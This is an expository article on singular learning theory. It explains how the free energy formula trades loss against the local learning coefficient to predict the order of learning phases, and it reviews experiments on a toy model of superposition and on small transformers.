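# Do learners acquire simple structure first? The ordering predicted by the loss–complexity tradeoff

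## What are loss and complexity, and why does learning trade one against the other?

Singular learning theory is a mathematical theory of Bayesian statistics for models, including neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce exactly the same behaviour. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it with students and collaborators over some twenty years and set out its main results in a 2009 book. The theory's central formula scores each kind of solution available to a model by how badly it fits the data and how complex it is. The balance between the two shifts as data accumulate, so the formula also implies an order in which a learner should take up its solutions. Real networks may not learn in that order, because nobody trains a large network in the way the theory assumes.

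### Losses, priors and posteriors

A parametrized model is a formula with adjustable numbers. In a neural network these numbers are the weights, and w stands for the full list. Each setting of w gives a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output for a given input. The loss of a rule on one example is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct output, so the loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9 and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. Lau, Furman and colleagues note in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) that common measures such as mean squared error and cross-entropy fit this pattern.

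The training loss, Lₙ(w), is the average of this loss over the n examples in a training set. The population loss, L(w), is its average over the distribution the examples came from. A network that has only memorized its training examples can have a training loss near zero but a high population loss. The theory concerns the shape of L, although in practice researchers can compute only Lₙ.

A Bayesian learner never settles on a single w. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution φ(w) that says how plausible each setting is before any data arrive, and then reweights every setting by how well it predicted the data. The result is the posterior:

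posterior(w) ∝ φ(w) · exp(−n Lₙ(w))

Because n is in the exponent, even a small difference in loss becomes decisive as the number of examples grows. If one setting's training loss is 0.1 higher than another's, then after 10 examples its relative weight is 0.37 times its initial value, and after 100 examples it is about 0.00005 times that value.

"Learning" here means the change in this distribution as the sample size n increases, where n counts the examples the learner has taken into account, not training steps. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) defines learning the same way. Daniel Murfet of the University of Melbourne, interviewed by Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, described it as a change of opinion in which new data rule out some parameters and make others more likely.

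The evidence is the probability that the model gives to the observed data, averaged over the prior, and the free energy F is minus its logarithm. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, shows that the learner's expected loss on the next example equals the expected rise in F from n to n + 1 examples. Free energy is thus a running total of prediction losses, with the learner predicting each example before seeing it. A single region of parameter space also has a free energy, defined by restricting the average to that region. The region's share of the posterior is proportional to e^(−F), so a region whose free energy is 5 lower than another's holds about 150 times as much of the posterior.

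### Complexity as volume

A region's evidence depends on how good its best parameter is and on how many nearby parameters do almost as well. The learning coefficient, λ, measures the second of these. Fix a small tolerance ε, collect all the parameters whose population loss is within ε of the best, and let V(ε) be the volume they occupy under the prior. As ε shrinks towards zero, this volume follows a law of the form

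V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number of at least 1. A low λ means that the volume shrinks slowly: there are many ways of being nearly right, and one need not specify the parameters very precisely to be among them. Lau and colleagues put this in bits. Once the error is small, halving it again takes about λ further bits of information about where the parameters lie.

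Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, works through two small cases. In the first, a single parameter w lies between −1 and 1, and the loss is w². The loss is at most ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2√ε. The volume therefore scales as ε to the power 1/2, so λ = 1/2. It has no logarithmic factor, so m = 1.

The second case has two parameters, a and b, each between −1 and 1, and the loss a²b². This loss is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the best parameters form a cross instead of a point. The loss is at most ε when |ab| ≤ √ε. In the quarter of the square where both numbers are positive, every b is acceptable as long as a is below √ε, which gives a strip of area √ε. For larger a, b has to stay below √ε/a, and adding up those heights gives a further √ε · log(1/√ε). The four quarters together have area

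4√ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε))

The power of ε is again 1/2, although there are now two parameters, and the logarithm makes m = 2. For the ordinary bowl a² + b², the acceptable parameters form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. At ε = 0.0001, the disc has an area of about 0.0003, while the neighbourhood of the cross has an area of about 0.22, roughly 700 times as large.

These answers follow from a rule for losses that are products of even powers, with a flat prior. A factor with exponent 2k contributes 1/(2k), λ is the smallest contribution, and m is the number of factors that tie for it. For example, a²b⁴ has λ = 1/4. Few real losses have this form, but Watanabe built the theory on a theorem of the algebraic geometer Heisuke Hironaka, which guarantees that a change of coordinates brings any analytic loss (one that equals its own power series near each point) into product form around its minima. The rule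 then needs a correction for how the new coordinates stretch volume.

Classical statistics doesn't need this machinery for regular models. In a regular model, such as linear regression, different parameters always give different predictions, and the loss near the single best point is a quadratic bowl. The volume law is ε^(d/2), where d is the number of parameters, so λ = d/2. Neural networks are singular, meaning they break these conditions. If every weight leading out of a unit is zero, the weights leading into it can take any value without affecting the output. Murfet gave Filan the example of a model with ten parameters whose loss, near some solution, is a sum of only eight squares. Two directions are free there, so λ is 4 instead of 5. If another solution of the same model uses all ten squares, it counts as more complex.

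This sense of "simple" is relative to the model and can differ greatly from the everyday sense. Lau and colleagues show this with a one-parameter model, w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x), in which f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 0, where the model computes the lookup table, w⁸ is extremely flat and λ is 1/16. At w = 1, where it computes the identity, λ is 1/2, so the random table is the simpler solution for this model. They acknowledge that the example is contrived, but they only suspect that the weights of real networks behave more like source code than like a dial between two functions. Joar Skalse had already objected to the theory on the grounds that a tendency towards low λ does not by itself explain why networks learn functions that a person would call simple.

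### The free energy formula

A phase is a region of parameter space around one kind of solution. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, cover the parameter space with a finite number of such regions, each with a lowest-loss point in its interior. In the small network they studied, the phases correspond to weight vectors that form polygons with different numbers of corners. The local learning coefficient, or LLC, is the learning coefficient of the volume around one such point, taking in only its neighbourhood. Writing L for the loss at the best point of a phase and λ for its LLC, the free energy of the phase is

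F = nL + λ log n + lower-order terms

The first term is the penalty for inaccuracy. Even the best parameter in the phase has an average loss of L per example, which adds up to nL over n examples.

The second term is a penalty for complexity. With n examples, a learner can hardly tell apart two parameters whose losses differ by less than about 1/n, so the parameters that keep their weight are roughly those with losses within 1/n of the best. By the volume law, they make up a fraction of the prior proportional to n^(−λ), ignoring logarithmic factors, and the negative logarithm of that fraction is λ log n. This penalty arises because the prior was spread over many parameters that the data later ruled out, and it is larger for solutions that need more precise tuning. The lower-order terms are −(m − 1) log log n and a part that stays bounded as n grows, which includes the phase's initial share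 of the prior. Chen and colleagues treat these terms as a constant.

The formula's two main terms grow at very different rates. Between n = 100 and n = 10,000, the first becomes a hundred times larger, while log n only doubles, from 4.6 to 9.2. A phase with high loss and low λ can therefore have the lowest free energy when n is small. Above a critical sample size, which depends on the differences in loss and in λ, a more accurate and more complex phase has lower free energy. If two phases have the same loss, the first terms cancel and the difference in free energy is (λ₁ − λ₂) log n, so the simpler phase's advantage grows with n. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies this case to competing solutions with comparable training loss.

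A regular model has no such tradeoff at this order. The coefficient is d/2 at every nondegenerate minimum, so the complexity terms are equal and cancel when solutions are compared, leaving only the losses and the constants. The coefficient λ can vary between solutions in the same parameter space only if the model is singular.

### Estimating the LLC

Exact values of λ are known for only a few kinds of model, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. The estimator of Lau and colleagues starts at a trained solution, w₀, and samples parameters near it. Each step follows the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data, adds random noise, and pulls the parameters back towards w₀. The sampler also divides the weight that ordinary Bayesian updating would give the data by log n, a setting that comes from Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012). The estimate is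 the average loss of the samples minus the loss at w₀, multiplied by n/log n. If the solution is simple, the loss rises little at the sampled points and the estimate is low. For the loss w², for example, the samples follow a bell curve on which w² averages log n/(2n), so the estimate is 1/2, the correct value. Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, which are chains of matrix multiplications with no nonlinearity and have known coefficients, and found it accurate up to 100 million parameters. For ResNet18, an image classifier, they had no true values and relied on differences between similar training runs. Murfet likewise told Filan that in language models he trusted changes in the estimate more than its absolute size.

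### What the theorem covers

The free energy formula is a theorem about Bayesian learning that requires a bounded parameter space and an analytic loss. It also requires relatively finite variance, which limits how much the advantage of the best parameter over any other can fluctuate from example to example. Watanabe notes that this condition holds if the model is regular or can represent the true distribution exactly, and that it generally fails otherwise. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data. Many networks also use activation functions with a kink, which are not analytic. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) leaves such networks to a separate theory. Finally, the formula describes the limit of large n, while any claim about which phase comes first compares free energies at finite n. Chen and colleagues acknowledge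 this tension and think experiments may have to settle it.

The larger gap is between Bayesian learning and ordinary training. Engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of examples. At any moment, a training run has one setting of w and no posterior. It progresses in steps, often passing over the same data many times, so the network can change completely while n stays fixed. Gradient descent also has to travel from one solution to the next, whereas a posterior can shift its mass between distant regions. Chen and colleagues therefore see no necessary relation between Bayesian transitions and those in ordinary training, and Murfet told Filan that applying the theory to gradient descent is not yet rigorously justified. Lau and colleagues suspect that the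 LLC also affects what gradient descent finds, but they claim a proof only for the Bayesian case.

In that case, a learner with few examples is predicted to favour simple, inaccurate solutions and to move to complex, accurate ones only as examples accumulate.

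## Why does the tradeoff predict that simple solutions come first?

Suppose a model has two phases, and phase 2 is more accurate than phase 1. If the lower-order terms are the same for both, the phase with the smaller value of nL + λ log n holds more of the posterior. Phase 2 starts to hold more of the posterior than phase 1 at the sample size where their free energies are equal.

### The critical sample size

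The equality is

nL₁ + λ₁ log n = nL₂ + λ₂ log n

where log is the natural logarithm. Moving the terms in n to one side and the terms in log n to the other gives

n / log n = (λ₂ − λ₁) / (L₁ − L₂)

The right-hand side is the rise in λ divided by the fall in L, and the n that solves the equation is the critical sample size. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* derives the same equation for agents that learn from rewards, with loss replaced by regret, the amount by which an agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible.

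The equation has no simple formula for n, but n is easy to find by trial. If the switch raises λ by 3 and lowers L by 0.05, the ratio is 60. Then n is about 352, because log 352 is 5.86 and 352/5.86 is about 60. Above n = 3, n/log n increases with n, so a larger ratio means a later switch.

A switch to lower loss also requires a rise in λ. If phase 2 had lower loss and the same or a lower λ, it would be preferred at every n where the formula holds, so there would be no switch. The same happens if λ rises only a little for a large fall in loss. Since n/log n never drops below about 2.72, there is no critical sample size when the ratio of the rise in λ to the fall in loss is smaller than that, and the more accurate phase is preferred from the start.

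If the constant terms are equal, each change of leading solution lowers the loss and raises λ. A solution that loses the lead doesn't regain it, because n grows faster than log n.

Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, apply this reasoning to a learner that infers a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. A program that gets some answers wrong may hold most of the posterior at small or moderate n if it fits well on average and has a low λ. As n grows, a correct program eventually holds most of the posterior instead. Murfet and Troiani also show that building error correction into a program can put an upper limit on its λ, so a program that is simple in this sense need not be short.

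The posterior switches quickly from one phase to the next because a phase's share of it depends exponentially on its free energy. In the example with a ratio of 60, phase 1 is ten times as probable as phase 2 at n = 295, and phase 2 is ten times as probable as phase 1 at n = 407. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes the posterior near such a switch as a mixture of the two phases, with all others exponentially suppressed. The learner therefore shifts its belief from one distinct solution to the other, without passing through a halfway solution.

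### Phases that never lead

With more than two phases, comparing neighbours is not enough. Consider a model with four, and ignore the constants:

| Phase | L | λ | F at n = 100 | F at n = 352 | F at n = 1,000 | F at n = 10,000 | F at n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 2 | 109.2 | 363.7 | 1,013.8 | 10,018.4 | 100,023.0 |
| D | 0.97 | 4.5 | 117.7 | 367.8 | 1,001.1 | 9,741.4 | 97,051.8 |
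| B | 0.95 | 5 | 118.0 | 363.7 | 984.5 | 9,546.1 | 95,057.6 |
| C | 0.945 | 20 | 186.6 | 449.9 | 1,083.2 | 9,634.2 | 94,730.3 |

A leads at first, then gives way to B near n = 352, where the ratio is 3/0.05 = 60. B gives way to C near n = 31,000, where the ratio is 15/0.005 = 3,000. C is only slightly more accurate than B and much more complex, so it needs nearly ninety times as much data to overtake B as B needed to overtake A.

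Phase D never has the lowest free energy, although its loss and complexity both lie between those of A and B. Its free energy is lower than A's only above n = 521, and lower than B's only below about n = 120. Even at n = 352, where A and B have equal free energy, D's is about 4 higher and its share of the posterior is about a sixtieth of either one's.

A picture makes the general rule clearer. Plot each phase as a point, with λ on the horizontal axis and L on the vertical axis. Dividing the free energy by n gives

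F/n = L + λ · (log n)/n

For a fixed n, points with the same free energy lie on a straight line with gradient −(log n)/n. The leader is the first phase that such a line touches as it slides up from below. The gradient is −0.046 at n = 100, −0.0069 at n = 1,000 and −0.00012 at n = 100,000. As data accumulate, the line flattens and the point of contact moves towards higher λ and lower L.

Only points on the lower convex boundary, the shape of a string pulled tight underneath the points, can touch the line. In the example, this boundary runs from A to B to C. At λ = 4.5, the segment from A to B has a loss of about 0.958. D has a loss of 0.97, which is above the segment, so it never touches the line. If D's loss were 0.955, it would be below the segment and would be the preferred solution from about n = 320 to n = 647.

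Chen and colleagues derive an equivalent condition on the slopes. Along any sequence of switches with equal constants, each segment of the boundary must be less steep than the one before. The loss falls by about 0.017 per unit of λ from A to B and by 0.0003 from B to C, so this route meets the condition. A route through D would break it, because the loss falls by 0.012 per unit of λ from A to D and then by 0.04 from D to B.

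Complexity alone therefore doesn't determine the order. Suppose a model can improve in two independent ways whose effects on λ and L add up. Improvement P raises λ by 10 and lowers L by 0.1, a ratio of 100. Improvement Q raises λ by 1 and lowers L by 0.002, a ratio of 500. The posterior shifts to the phase with P near n = 650 and to the phase with both near n = 4,200, even though Q adds a tenth as much complexity as P. The phase with Q alone never dominates the posterior. This is why a complicated pattern that is frequent in the data may come before a simple one that is rare.

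"Simple first" is therefore true in a limited sense. The phases that become preferred do so in order of increasing λ, but the learner may skip a simple phase because a more complex one reduces the loss by much more relative to its added complexity.

### A test on a toy model of superposition

Checking the critical sample size requires a network whose phases, losses and learning coefficients are all available. Chen and colleagues used a small one, the toy model of superposition, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions to hold them.

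The network receives six numbers, compresses them into two, and tries to reconstruct the original six. In each example only one of the six inputs is nonzero. Chance decides which one, and its value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The network's output is

ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where x is the input, W is a table of weights with two rows and six columns, b is a list of six biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction.

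Each column of W is an arrow in the plane that represents one input. When input i is active, the network maps it to a point along arrow i, then computes each output from how far that point extends along the corresponding arrow. Two arrows at a right angle or wider don't interfere, because the reading is zero or negative and ReLU removes it. Four arrows of length 1 can therefore form a square and reproduce four inputs exactly, while the network ignores the other two. With five or six arrows, some must be less than a right angle apart, so an active input also produces a small false reading on its neighbours. Negative biases suppress these false readings but reduce accuracy somewhat.

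The solutions thus form regular polygons, which Chen and colleagues call k-gons. In the 5-gon, five of the six inputs have arrows and the network ignores the sixth. In the 6-gon, all six have arrows.

| Solution | L | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| 5⁺-gon | 0.06180 | 8.5 |
| 6-gon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

The values of λ here are half the number of directions in which the loss rises. The network has 18 parameters, twelve weights and six biases. Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss, which leaves 17 directions in which the loss of the 6-gon rises, so its λ is 8.5. In the 5-gon, the unused arrow's two weights and its bias can also vary over a range without affecting the loss. That leaves 14 directions, so λ is 7. The 5⁺-gon is a variant in which the bias of the ignored input has a particular positive value. The network then outputs a constant guess for that input,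 which is slightly better than outputting zero, but the bias is no longer free and the unused arrow has to be zero.

The 5⁺-gon is an example of a phase that never leads, because it has the same λ as the 6-gon and a higher loss L. Switching from the 5-gon to the 6-gon raises λ by 1.5 and lowers L by 0.02055. Allowing for the prior, Chen and colleagues predicted that this switch would happen at n = 601.

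They then sampled the posterior directly, with a method that visits each region of parameter space roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. For each sample size, they generated ten datasets, ran six chains of 5,000 steps on each, and kept every tenth step. They sorted the sampled parameters by the number of corners of the polygon and the number of positive biases. The 6-gon became more common than the 5-gon between n = 600 and n = 700. Because the sorting rule can make mistakes, they also grouped similar sampled parameters and inspected the groups by eye, which confirmed the switch in the same interval.

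Versions with fewer inputs agreed with the theory, though they test it less sharply. With five inputs, the samples moved from the 4-gon to the 5-gon. As the formula had predicted, the 4⁺-gon never led, even though its loss (0.057) is lower than the 4-gon's (0.067). It fails for the same reason as D: the 5-gon's loss is only 0.016, and the boundary passes well below the 4⁺-gon. With four inputs, the 4-gon reconstructs everything perfectly, and it led at every sample size tested. Chen and colleagues count this as a prediction of the theory because no triangle reaches zero loss. However, zero loss doesn't quite guarantee that the 4-gon always leads, since the formula would allow a simpler triangle to lead at very small n.

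The agreement for six inputs also depends on a factor of two. Chen and colleagues define the model's probabilities using half the squared error, but they leave out the half when they define L. Keeping it would halve the difference in loss and move the predicted switch from n = 601 to about n = 1,300. So 601 is the right prediction to compare with the samples only if the sampler used the squared error without the half.

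### What the constant terms do

The figure of 601 includes more than loss and λ. If each phase has a constant term c in its free energy, the condition for a switch becomes

n(L₁ − L₂) = (λ₂ − λ₁) log n + (c₂ − c₁)

Without the constants, the ratio for the two polygons is 1.5/0.02055 = 73, and the switch would come at about n = 445, well outside the interval where it occurred in the samples.

The difference comes from the prior. Chen and colleagues used a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for every parameter. This prior makes large weights less plausible and adds half the sum of the squared parameters to c. It adds 6.38 for the 6-gon, which has six arrows of length 1.32, and 3.62 for the 5-gon, which has five of length 1.17. Because the 6-gon's contribution is about 2.75 higher, its prior density is about a sixteenth of the 5-gon's. It takes another 156 examples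 to make up for this.

Changing the prior's standard deviation also moves the predicted switch, without affecting the loss or learning coefficient of any solution. Doubling it divides the handicap by four and brings the switch forward to about n = 485, while halving it multiplies the handicap by four and delays the switch until about n = 1,040.

Dividing the condition by log n gives an effective rise in complexity of (λ₂ − λ₁) + (c₂ − c₁)/log n, so the constants matter less as n grows, but their contribution shrinks only as 1/log n. For the polygons, the constants add 0.43 to a rise of 1.5. Chen and colleagues give a second case, the switch from the 4⁺-gon to the 5-gon with six inputs, where the prior moves the predicted critical size from 327 to 380.

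Unequal constants can also break the rule that λ must rise. Suppose phase 2 has a loss 0.02 lower and a λ 1 lower than phase 1, but a constant 10 higher because the prior gives it about 22,000 times less weight. Phase 1 then leads until about n = 230, and the switch to phase 2 makes the solution simpler and more accurate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that mixed cases like this are hard to treat in general.

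A strong prior can remove a switch. In the four-phase example, A's advantage over B peaks at about 9.3, at n = 60. If B's constant were lower than A's by more than that, B would be ahead of A at every sample size. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* makes the same point in general terms and treats the size of the neglected terms as an empirical question. The claim that simple solutions come first therefore depends on the prior not favouring complex ones too heavily.

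### Using the formula at finite n

The free energy formula describes the limit of large n, and no theorem establishes how large n must be for the formula to predict accurately when a switch happens. In the toy model, Chen and colleagues trust the comparison only above about n = 400. Below that, the posterior spreads out, many samples lie far from any polygon, and high-loss variants of the 4-gon begin to matter. The predicted switch at n = 380 is just below this threshold. At n = 4,000, sampling is difficult because the posterior is so concentrated that most chains stay close to where they started. The reliable evidence therefore comes from a fairly narrow range of sample sizes, which contains one clear switch.

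The constants are poorly understood. Chen and colleagues assume that the prior density at each solution is the main contribution, and for the 5-gon they have only a lower bound, because the unused bias can be any sufficiently negative number. In other networks, the log log n term may also differ between phases. If the multiplicities of two phases differ by one, this term changes their relative free energy by 1.9 at n = 601, not much less than the prior's 2.75. Murfet and Troiani expect lower-order terms to be especially important when inferring programs, and they regard the learning coefficient as a starting point.

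The timing of the switch also depends on chance in the data, because the theorem uses the training loss at each solution, which the calculation replaces with the population loss. If the difference between the losses of A and B varies from example to example with a standard deviation of 0.2, the total difference over 352 examples has a standard deviation of about 3.8, which is enough to move the switch by around 90 examples in either direction. Averaging over many datasets, as Chen and colleagues did, hides much of this variation.

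The condition of relatively finite variance is also a difficulty, because it is least secure for the simple, inaccurate phases that are supposed to lead early. In the setting of *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, the condition follows from the paper's other assumptions at the best solutions. It needs a separate check at an inferior solution with free directions, and this matters because every switch of the kind discussed here starts from an inferior solution.

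Finally, one must know the candidate phases beforehand. To decide which phases lie on the convex boundary, one needs the loss and learning coefficient of every serious competitor, and omitting even one can change the answer. Someone who knew only about A, D and C would predict that D leads from n = 521 until C overtakes it, when in fact D never leads. For the toy model with six inputs, Chen and colleagues catalogued 18 families of solutions, and even there they don't claim to have found them all. Nobody has such a catalogue for a large network, so the formula can't predict when the learner will switch phases or which ones it will skip. It still predicts that the estimated LLC should go up when the loss drops from one plateau to the next, and researchers can check this during training.

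## Do trained networks become more complex as their loss falls?

Researchers apply the free energy formula to ordinary training by modeling the optimizer's path as an idealized Bayesian process. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* describes how they then derive predictions about the stages of training from singular learning theory and test them on networks trained by gradient descent. The main prediction is a pattern of opposing staircases, in which the loss falls in steps while the estimated LLC rises in steps. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* predicts the same pattern for agents that learn from rewards. Chen and colleagues found it in the toy model of superposition. The results are mixed in transformers, the type of network behind current language models, where the LLC rises in some stages of training and falls in others, even while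 the network keeps improving.

### Gradient descent on the toy model

Chen and colleagues trained the network with six inputs on a fixed set of 1,000 examples, in batches of 20, for 4,500 passes through the data (225,000 steps). Each run started at a 4-gon with a little random noise added to the parameters. They chose this start because such runs tend to pass through several high-loss solutions early on, which makes transitions easier to observe. In a second set of 400 runs, they started from random samples of the posterior at n = 100 and trained for 5,000 passes. They estimated the LLC during training in both sets.

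In a typical run with a transition, the loss stayed level for a long time, dropped suddenly, and then levelled off again. The losses at the plateaus matched those of polygon solutions that Chen and colleagues had already catalogued. Many of these were variants of the 4-gon in which a large negative bias holds one or more outputs at zero, so the network fails to reproduce those inputs. Each minus sign marks a corner disabled in this way, and each plus sign, as before, marks an ignored input for which the network outputs a constant guess. The 4⁺⁺⁻-gon, for example, has three working corners, one disabled corner and two constant guesses.

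The longest sequence that Chen and colleagues list has four solutions:

| Solution | Inputs reproduced | L | Estimated λ | Exact λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4⁺⁺⁻-gon | 3 | 0.153 | 4.1 | unknown |
| 4⁺-gon | 4 | 0.104 | 5.8 | unknown |
| 5-gon | 5 | 0.069 | 7.7 | 7 |
| 5⁺-gon | 5 | 0.062 | 9.9 | 8.5 |

The other sequences run from 4-gons with more disabled corners to 4-gons with fewer. Across all the sequences, the estimated LLC rose at each of the eight different transitions. Seven of the runs from 30 random seeds made a transition, and an appendix plots all seven.

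The sequence in the table also fits the slope condition for posterior switches, which requires each transition to reduce the loss by less per unit of λ than the one before. The reductions are about 0.029, 0.018 and 0.003 per unit of estimated λ, but the first two are too uncertain to rank because the λ estimate for the 4⁺-gon has a standard deviation of 1.5.

The starting points favoured the prediction, because λ had much more room to rise than to fall from either kind. The 4-gons and their damaged variants have the lowest estimated λ in the catalogue, and a posterior sample at n = 100 is still likely to be a simple solution.

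Training also missed the best solution, the 6-gon. No run switched to it from the 5-gon, although that switch is the clearest one in the posterior. Chen and colleagues say that the switch may still happen in training, but with a low probability at each step.

### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues propose that every transition a network makes in training has a matching transition in the posterior, between the same two phases. They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. The hypothesis allows the posterior to have transitions that don't occur in training, so the missing switch to the 6-gon doesn't refute it. For example, a barrier of high loss may block gradient descent without preventing the transition in the posterior.

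The hypothesis requires only that the two phases change places in the ranking by free energy at some sample size. A third phase may rank first throughout, as in the example of the move from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon. With the losses, coefficients and prior terms that Chen and colleagues give, the 5⁺-gon overtakes the 5-gon near n = 1,600, by which time the 6-gon is far ahead of both. At n = 1,000, the size of the training set, the formula ranks the 6-gon first, the 5-gon second and the 5⁺-gon third. Gradient descent thus moved from the second-ranked of these solutions to the third and never reached the first. The loss fell and λ rose, as predicted, but the move went against the posterior ranking at that sample size.

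Chen and colleagues call the evidence for a posterior counterpart inconclusive for two of the eight transitions. Both transitions start from 4-gons with three disabled corners. When they sampled carefully around each solution, the estimated λ rose only from 1.9 to 2.1 in one transition and from 1.6 to 1.7 in the other, with standard deviations between about 0.8 and 1.0. The posterior switches would occur at very small n, where a slight change in λ or in the constant terms can create or remove a switch. Better values for these terms are needed to determine from the formula whether the two switches exist.

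The theory is also weakly supported for most of the other transitions. Seven of the eight start from some kind of 4-gon, where the loss function is not analytic and the exact λ for six inputs is unknown. Only the transition from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon has exact coefficients at both ends.

### Stages in two transformers

For larger networks, researchers have no catalogue of solutions to compare with the plateaus. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues instead used the LLC to divide training into stages, then looked for changes in the network during each stage (*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, 2024).

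The first network is a language model with about 3 million parameters, which learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. It consists of two layers of attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. The second network has about 50,000 parameters and learns linear regression. Its input is a series of examples, each pairing a list of numbers x with an output y. Each y is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, plus noise, and the weights change from one series to the next. To predict y well, the network must estimate the current weights from earlier examples in the series. This is an example of in-context learning, in which a network learns from its input without any change to its parameters.

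Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at many points in training, smoothed the curve, and placed a stage boundary wherever it levelled off. The boundaries depend on the amount of smoothing, the spacing of the measurements and the threshold for counting the curve as level. Once those are chosen, the procedure needs no further judgement. It divided each network's training into five stages.

| Stage | Training steps | Main change |
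|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The language model predicts each token from the one before it |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use word position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Some heads in the first layer begin to focus on the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Heads in the second layer learn to continue repeated sequences |
| LM5 | after 17,000 | No significant change found |
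| LR1 | 0–1,000 | The regression model makes the best guess that ignores the earlier examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | It learns to use the earlier examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | It improves on typical inputs but gets worse on unusually large ones |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | The changes of LR3 continue and spread to earlier layers |
| LR5 | after 320,000 | No significant change found |

The heads that form in LM3 and LM4 work together as an induction circuit. When a token repeats, the circuit finds its first appearance and predicts the token that followed it there. Hoogland and colleagues illustrate this with the opening of a Harry Potter novel. The model's vocabulary splits "Dursley" into several tokens, and after LM4 the model is better at completing the name if it has already appeared in the passage. These heads began to connect with each other during LM2, before any measurable change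 in the model's predictions or in what the heads attended to.

In LR2, the regression model's predictions improve as it learns to use the earlier examples, and its estimated LLC rises, as the theory predicts. Both networks also learn a crude rule before a better one. The language model uses only the current token before it uses longer sequences, and the regression model predicts the average before it starts using the examples.

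The first two stage boundaries in the regression model are visible in its loss curve, but most of the language model's are not. Murfet told Filan that without the LLC results, reading stages into the small bumps of the language model's loss curve would have felt like reading tea leaves. Standard measures of curvature revealed only one of the regression model's four boundaries. The stages are fairly repeatable, though. Hoogland and colleagues trained each network with five random seeds and found LM1 to LM4 in every run of the language model and all five stages in every run of the regression model.

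These results link changes in the LLC to changes in the network, but they don't show that one causes the other. Hoogland and colleagues leave the causal question to future work. The published version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), drops "drives" from the title and claims only "suggestive evidence" of a link.

### Stages in which complexity falls

The estimated LLC falls in LM3, LR3 and LR4. In LR3 and LR4, the regression model becomes simpler while still improving on typical inputs. In LM3, the estimate falls even though the language model is building part of its induction circuit, which one might expect to make it more complex.

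A Bayesian learner shouldn't become simpler as its loss falls when the constant terms are equal, since a switch to lower loss then requires a rise in λ. Hoogland and colleagues point out that a fall in λ at constant loss also lowers free energy. This may explain why training favours the simpler solution once the loss has almost stopped falling, but not why the network first spent tens of thousands of steps becoming more complex. Hoogland and colleagues regard a full account of these stages as an open problem.

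Hoogland and colleagues partly explain the fall in λ for the regression model. During LR3 and LR4, many weights in its final normalization layer, which rescales the network's internal signals, shrink to zero. The network then computes its prediction from a handful of internal dimensions, and many other parameters no longer affect the output. Each unused parameter lowers λ, so they conjecture that this causes part of the fall. For LM3, they suggest only that heads may be interacting. A single λ for the whole network can't show which heads are responsible. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) instead measured individual components of a two-layer transformer and traced how its heads took on different roles during training.

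A smaller transformer shows a similar fall in the LLC. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer network with two attention heads to sort lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. Over roughly the first hundred steps, the loss fell steeply and the LLC rose quickly, as predicted. Both then stayed roughly level while the two heads handled overlapping ranges of numbers. Finally, the heads came to handle separate ranges, and both the loss and the LLC fell.

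Weight decay might explain the fall in the LLC, since it pulls every weight towards zero during training and so could push a network towards simpler solutions. But when Urdshals and Urdshals removed it, the LLC still fell, although the division between the heads became weaker and noisier. The division can't be the whole cause either, because the LLC also fell slightly in a network with only one head. The network also doesn't seem to be discarding memorized examples, since its loss on new lists matched its loss on the training lists throughout.

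In both transformer experiments, the simpler solution was also more specialized. The regression model became worse at inputs larger than those typical of its training data. Urdshals and Urdshals trained a second sorting network on lists whose numbers were closer together, with an average gap of 2.2 instead of 4.7. Its LLC fell further than the first network's, while its loss on the more widely spaced lists increased. By the end of training, one head copied numbers from the whole range and the other made small corrections to the first head's output. A lower LLC on the training distribution therefore doesn't mean that the network has learned a more general rule.

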